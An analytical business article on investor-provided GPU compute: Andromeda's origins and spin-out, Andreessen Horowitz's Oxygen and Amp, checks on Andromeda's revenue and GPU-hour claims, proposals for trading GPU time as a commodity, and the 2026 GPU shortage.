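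This is consistent with the reply on Hacker News that the cluster was also meant to support startups that needed GPUs. Friedman and Gross took on a nine-figure commitment, charged little above cost by the available accounts, and had staff calling around for more chips when the first ones ran out. That is more than they needed to do just to attract founders. Helping startups they already partly owned was also in their own interest, since they would profit if those startups succeeded.

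The criticism would be stronger if founders had given up a larger stake, or turned down a better investor, to get the chips. EvolutionaryScale would be a good case to check because its founders started the company a month after the cluster's launch, needed an unusually large amount of computing power and took seed money from Friedman and Gross. It is not on record whether the GPUs influenced their decision to take the money.

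## Investor-provided compute after 2023: other funds and the Andromeda company

In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz began a larger programme of the same kind, called Oxygen. The Information, citing a person who had discussed it with the firm's partners, reported that the firm had secured thousands of chips and was renting them to companies it had backed. It planned to have more than 20,000, about eight times Andromeda's original number.

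### Oxygen

Oxygen's terms were more explicit than Andromeda's. Mascarenhas (2025), in *Andreessen Horowitz’s Midha on Its Compute Cluster*, reports that Andreessen Horowitz offered startups GPUs and cash for equity. Anjney Midha, the partner who ran the programme, aimed for a stake of 20% to 25% in each company. He invested about $120 million in Black Forest Labs, which makes image-generation models, and also supplied it with GPUs. He gave no separate price for the GPUs, so it is unclear how much of the stake was payment for them.

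Midha first planned to split one cluster among several startups, as Friedman and Gross had done. By September 2025, Oxygen had several clusters, some rented and some bought, from different cloud providers. Demand had outgrown the first cluster, and the startups wanted different kinds of machines. Midha said a startup could easily find 50 or 60 GPUs elsewhere but had few options for more than 2,000 that ran reliably.

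Midha declined to say how many chips the firm had, then put the number at "several thousands", which suggests that it had not reached 20,000. He also said that Oxygen had saved its startups hundreds of millions of dollars. With 5,000 GPUs, saving $200 million in a year would require a discount of more than $4.50 per GPU per hour, but H100s cost about $2.80 an hour on long contracts in 2023. He was probably including the cost of long contracts that the startups did not have to sign.

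### Why few investors followed

By October 2024, Patel and Nishball considered investors' clusters a separate business model, citing Andromeda, Computefund.ai and Andreessen Horowitz's planned cluster. These investors could undercut neoclouds because they could also make money from their stakes in the startups. If a startup rents 512 H100s for a month at a discount of $1 per GPU-hour, the provider gives up about $370,000. A neocloud loses that money, but an investor who owns 20% of the startup gets it back if the extra computing adds $1.9 million to the company's value. The neocloud also has to reassure its lenders, who dislike short bookings even at full price.

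Many rival venture firms were reluctant to offer chips, according to Mascarenhas. Cost is a likely reason. Renting 20,000 H100s for a year at $2.80 an hour would cost about $490 million, roughly what Midha invested in startups during his first two years at the firm. A smaller investor with three or four model-building startups would also struggle to keep a cluster busy between training runs. An investor who has signed a long lease loses money if rents fall, as on-demand H100 prices did in autumn 2024. Founders could also turn to startup programmes run by the big clouds, CoreWeave and Nvidia.

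Midha has since left Andreessen Horowitz and founded Amp, which buys computing power for a group of startups, universities and other organisations. Amp has raised more than $1.3 billion from Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, several cloud providers and others, according to a New York Times article republished by The Star as *Startup raises US$1.3bil for an AI ‘grid’* (2026). Startups that join contribute money, or sometimes training data or the models they build. Members include ElevenLabs, an early Andromeda user, and Periodic Labs, whose chief executive, Liam Fedus, said the main benefit was collective bargaining with data-centre operators.

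In *Anjney Midha's Plan to Radically Lower the Price of Compute*, an episode of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, Midha complains that small labs have to sign large, long contracts for capacity they often leave unused. Andromeda set out to solve much the same problem in 2023, but Amp's members don't have to be companies that one investor has picked.

### Andromeda becomes a company

Andromeda also opened to outsiders. In November 2023, Gross hired Wil Moushey to run it. Moushey had worked on government data-centre projects and at the hedge fund Bridgewater. The cluster later became a separate company with backing from NFDG and Paradigm, a venture firm known mainly for cryptocurrency investments. The date of the spin-out is uncertain. SiliconANGLE's *On-demand GPU startup Andromeda raises funding at $1.5B valuation* (2026) puts Andromeda's launch about two years before March 2026. This may refer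 to the company, since the cluster was older.

When Friedman and Gross joined Meta in 2025, Nanos and colleagues thought Andromeda's future was uncertain. But Upstarts Media reported that Andromeda's annual revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $100 million that year, up from more than $50 million in 2024. In March 2026 Paradigm invested again at a valuation of $1.5 billion, bringing its total investment to $60 million. The size of the latest investment is not public. Andromeda then had about 20 employees and had just opened a San Francisco office, while Moushey worked from Miami.

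Friedman and Gross no longer have an active relationship with the company. When Gross posted in January 2026 that he was building a "compute desk" for Meta, people contacted Moushey to ask about it, and he usually referred them to Gross.

NFDG's portfolio companies no longer get preferential treatment, though many are still customers, so founders don't have to accept Friedman and Gross as investors to use the service. Andromeda now has to earn its profit from the rentals themselves, which removes the main reason for charging startups less than the market rate.

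### How the business works

Andromeda starts by looking for GPUs that their owners aren't using. The company says possible sources now also include government-backed clouds and AI labs with spare machines. It also runs the popular website gpulist.ai.

Its engineers then test each cluster's GPUs, CPUs, storage, network and security against a common standard. A faulty drive or a bad connection can stop a training run even if the GPUs work.

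Andromeda then negotiates a contract with the provider, keeping the terms as standard as it can. A customer who rents from several providers gets a single invoice. The company also offers an index of market prices by GPU type and region, which customers can use when they negotiate with providers.

Software then matches the capacity to a customer's job. The customer can reserve GPUs for a fixed period, rent them on demand, or take "spot" capacity, which is usually cheaper because the provider can reclaim it at short notice. While the job runs, Andromeda's staff watch for faults and sometimes help with the training code.

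Storage was a weak point because each provider had its own system and some had no shared storage, so a job could run well on one cluster and slowly on the next. In July 2026 Andromeda announced a partnership with the storage company WEKA, whose software can combine the drives already inside the GPU servers into one shared store. In a sales announcement, WEKA (2026) says that a new system takes as little as ten minutes to set up, and that some teams' software now loads in 30 seconds instead of three minutes. Andromeda probably benefits more from being able to offer clusters that came without shared storage. The partnership appears to be the company's most recent public news.

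### Do the company's figures add up?

Upstarts Media reports that Andromeda manages "tens of thousands" of GPUs at any given time. That is hard to reconcile with revenue of $100 million a year if the revenue includes all the rent customers pay.

The calculation needs a rental price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 per GPU-hour for H100s in mid-October 2026, based on actual transactions. At that price, full-time rental would bring in:

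| GPUs | GPU-hours a year | Annual rent | $100 million as a share of rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 35 million | $96 million | 104% |
| 20,000 | 175 million | $480 million | 21% |
| 38,000 | 333 million | $912 million | 11% |

Prices were probably lower in 2025, but even at $1 per GPU-hour, 20,000 GPUs would have earned $175 million. Customers may have used them only part of the time, but a company that leased 20,000 GPUs and rented out a fifth of them would lose a great deal of money, and Andromeda is reportedly profitable.

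Andromeda more likely counts much of its revenue net. A company that leases GPUs and sublets them normally records the whole rent as revenue, while a broker records only its commission. If so, Andromeda keeps about 11% to 21% of the rent, which roughly fits the "small spread" that Upstarts Media describes. Customer budgets also support this reading. Andromeda's customers typically spend $250 million to $500 million a year on computing, so if even one of them spent all of that through Andromeda, the gross rent would exceed the company's reported revenue.

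The 2024 figure may have been calculated differently, with the company recording the full rent as revenue. Renting out 4,000 GPUs a little over half the time at $2.74 an hour would bring in $50 million a year. If the company later moved from leasing to brokerage, the two run rates aren't comparable, and its business could have grown much more than twofold.

Andromeda also says it has handled more than a billion GPU-hours in three years, which is an average of about 38,000 GPUs running continuously. It had only about 4,000 in early 2024. If it averaged 4,000 for the first nine months, it would have needed an average of about 49,000 over the remaining 27. With steady growth, it would have had roughly 95,000 by the end. In March 2026 the company was still hoping to reach 100,000 that year, so a billion hours is possible only on a generous reading.

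The heading of Andromeda's account and the WEKA announcement both use "billions" for the number of GPU-hours. Two billion hours would require an average of 76,000 GPUs over the three years, which does not fit the other figures at all. The announcement describes the hours as "supported", a term that may include hours on machines customers rented directly or hours they have booked but not yet used.

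The reported number of providers also varies. SiliconANGLE reported more than 100 in March, and WEKA reported more than 50 in July. SiliconANGLE's figure may include every provider whose GPUs Andromeda can offer, while WEKA's may include only those it is currently using.

### Trading GPU time like wheat

Matt Huang, a co-founder of Paradigm, thinks GPU time could become a commodity. He compares it to wheat, which varies in quality but can be traded in bulk because the trade has agreed on grades. Andromeda compares it to natural gas, which producers once sold to particular buyers under rigid contracts. Trading hubs and standard contracts made it much easier to sell gas to whoever needed it. If Andromeda's tests worked like grain grades, a lab could order 512 H100s for a month without caring who owned them.

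Traders could then sell futures, contracts that fix a price now for GPU time later. A startup might buy one to protect itself against rising prices. Jeong Seung-pil (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, cites figures from the trading platform Ornn showing that the price of renting an H100 rose from $2.69 an hour in early August to $3.28 on 7 September. At the September price, renting 512 H100s for a month would have cost a startup about $220,000 more than at the August price. A future bought in August could have covered the difference.

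But if the contract paid out in cash, the startup would still have had to find 512 GPUs. "You can’t run a $50 million training workload on a financial derivative," Moushey told Upstarts Media. He also said that computing power isn't like gold or coffee, because "You can’t just deliver it." Unused GPU time is lost, so a seller can't store it until the price improves. And 512 GPUs scattered across eight buildings mostly can't train one large model. Midha similarly said of Oxygen that neither data centres nor the labs' needs are interchangeable.

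Even the price is hard to establish. EconoTimes put the transaction price of an H100 at $2.74 in the same week that the median advertised price was $3.53, 29% higher. The two sides of a futures contract would have to agree on which price to use.

Huang and Moushey disagree less than their comparisons suggest. Both think someone has to test and standardise the hardware first, and Moushey expects financial products to rely on a marketplace like his. The harder question for Paradigm is whether Andromeda would profit from standardisation. If GPUs became as interchangeable as wheat, customers would have less need of an expert to choose them, and Andromeda could not charge as much for each deal. It would have to make up the difference by handling more deals or by setting the grades everyone used.

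Other startups want that position. Hyperbolic raised $30 million in October 2026 to build a "compute grid" on which customers could resell GPU time they don't need. It lists Pika, one of Andromeda's early users, among the companies it supports. In November, Compute Desk raised $45 million to make computing power something people can trade and hedge (Shen, 2026, *Compute pricing startup raises $45M Lightspeed-led seed*). The company bases its price indices on invoices and is developing a clearing system to help ensure that both sides of a trade get what they agreed. Nexithon Technologies' *Compute Desk Wants to Give GPU Hours a Price Tape* (2026) calls that the difficult part, because clusters differ and unused time is worthless. Ornn's founders prefer the comparison with electricity, and told theCUBE that they already list price indices on exchanges such as Bloomberg.

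Moushey thinks the biggest obstacle is credit, since only "a handful of balance sheets" can finance very large clusters. Marble, which launched in November with $11 million, plans to arrange loans for smaller GPU operators. Nexithon Technologies' *Marble's $11M Bet* (2026) explains that lenders want to know who will rent the GPUs, at what price and for how long, and many operators can't produce a contract that satisfies them. Graded hardware and a trusted price might help. Much of this market is still only planned. Hyperbolic has yet to launch its spot market, and Marble expects to arrange its first loans in early 2027.

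### The shortage of 2026

These companies are raising money during another GPU shortage. In April 2026, *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, had risen from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months. By 7 September, the B200, a Blackwell chip, cost $6.75 an hour, according to Ornn. On 28 November it cost $9.52, according to *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026). These prices come from several indices, but differences in method are unlikely to explain a threefold rise. The neocloud Nebius also raised its on-demand prices for four Nvidia GPUs by 17% to 21% in October (Scott, 2026, in the Foreign Policy Journal).

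Old chips have held their value too. An H100 rents for $2.74 an hour, about what it cost on a long contract in 2023. Jeong attributes the demand to companies that can't get enough newer chips.

The shortage has some benefits for Andromeda. CoreWeave has raised its minimum contract from one year to three, according to Tunguz, so a startup that needs GPUs for a month again has good reason to use an intermediary. Any capacity that Andromeda leased at low prices is also worth more now. It has tended to stockpile capacity when prices dip, as they did in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that unsettled the market.

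But Andromeda depends on finding idle GPUs, and there are fewer in a shortage. A provider with a waiting list has little reason to pay someone to find it customers. The company maintains that supply is not the problem, and that plenty of capacity sits unused because buyers and sellers can't find or trust each other. That is harder to believe now that B200 rents are more than three times as high as in February. The shortage also strengthens Moushey's case against relying on derivatives, because a payout is little use to a lab that can't find GPUs at any price.

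Some customers may leave even if the supply holds up. The anonymous founder who praised Andromeda's engineers to Upstarts Media expected startups like theirs to stay as long as Andromeda spared them from debugging clusters, but said that a large enough company might eventually run its own. That is plausible because, if Andromeda keeps 11% of the rent, a customer spending $250 million a year through it pays about $27 million for the service, enough to hire a sizeable engineering team. Andromeda would then need new startups to replace the ones that had outgrown it. If only a few very large AI companies survive, they can deal with data centres directly.
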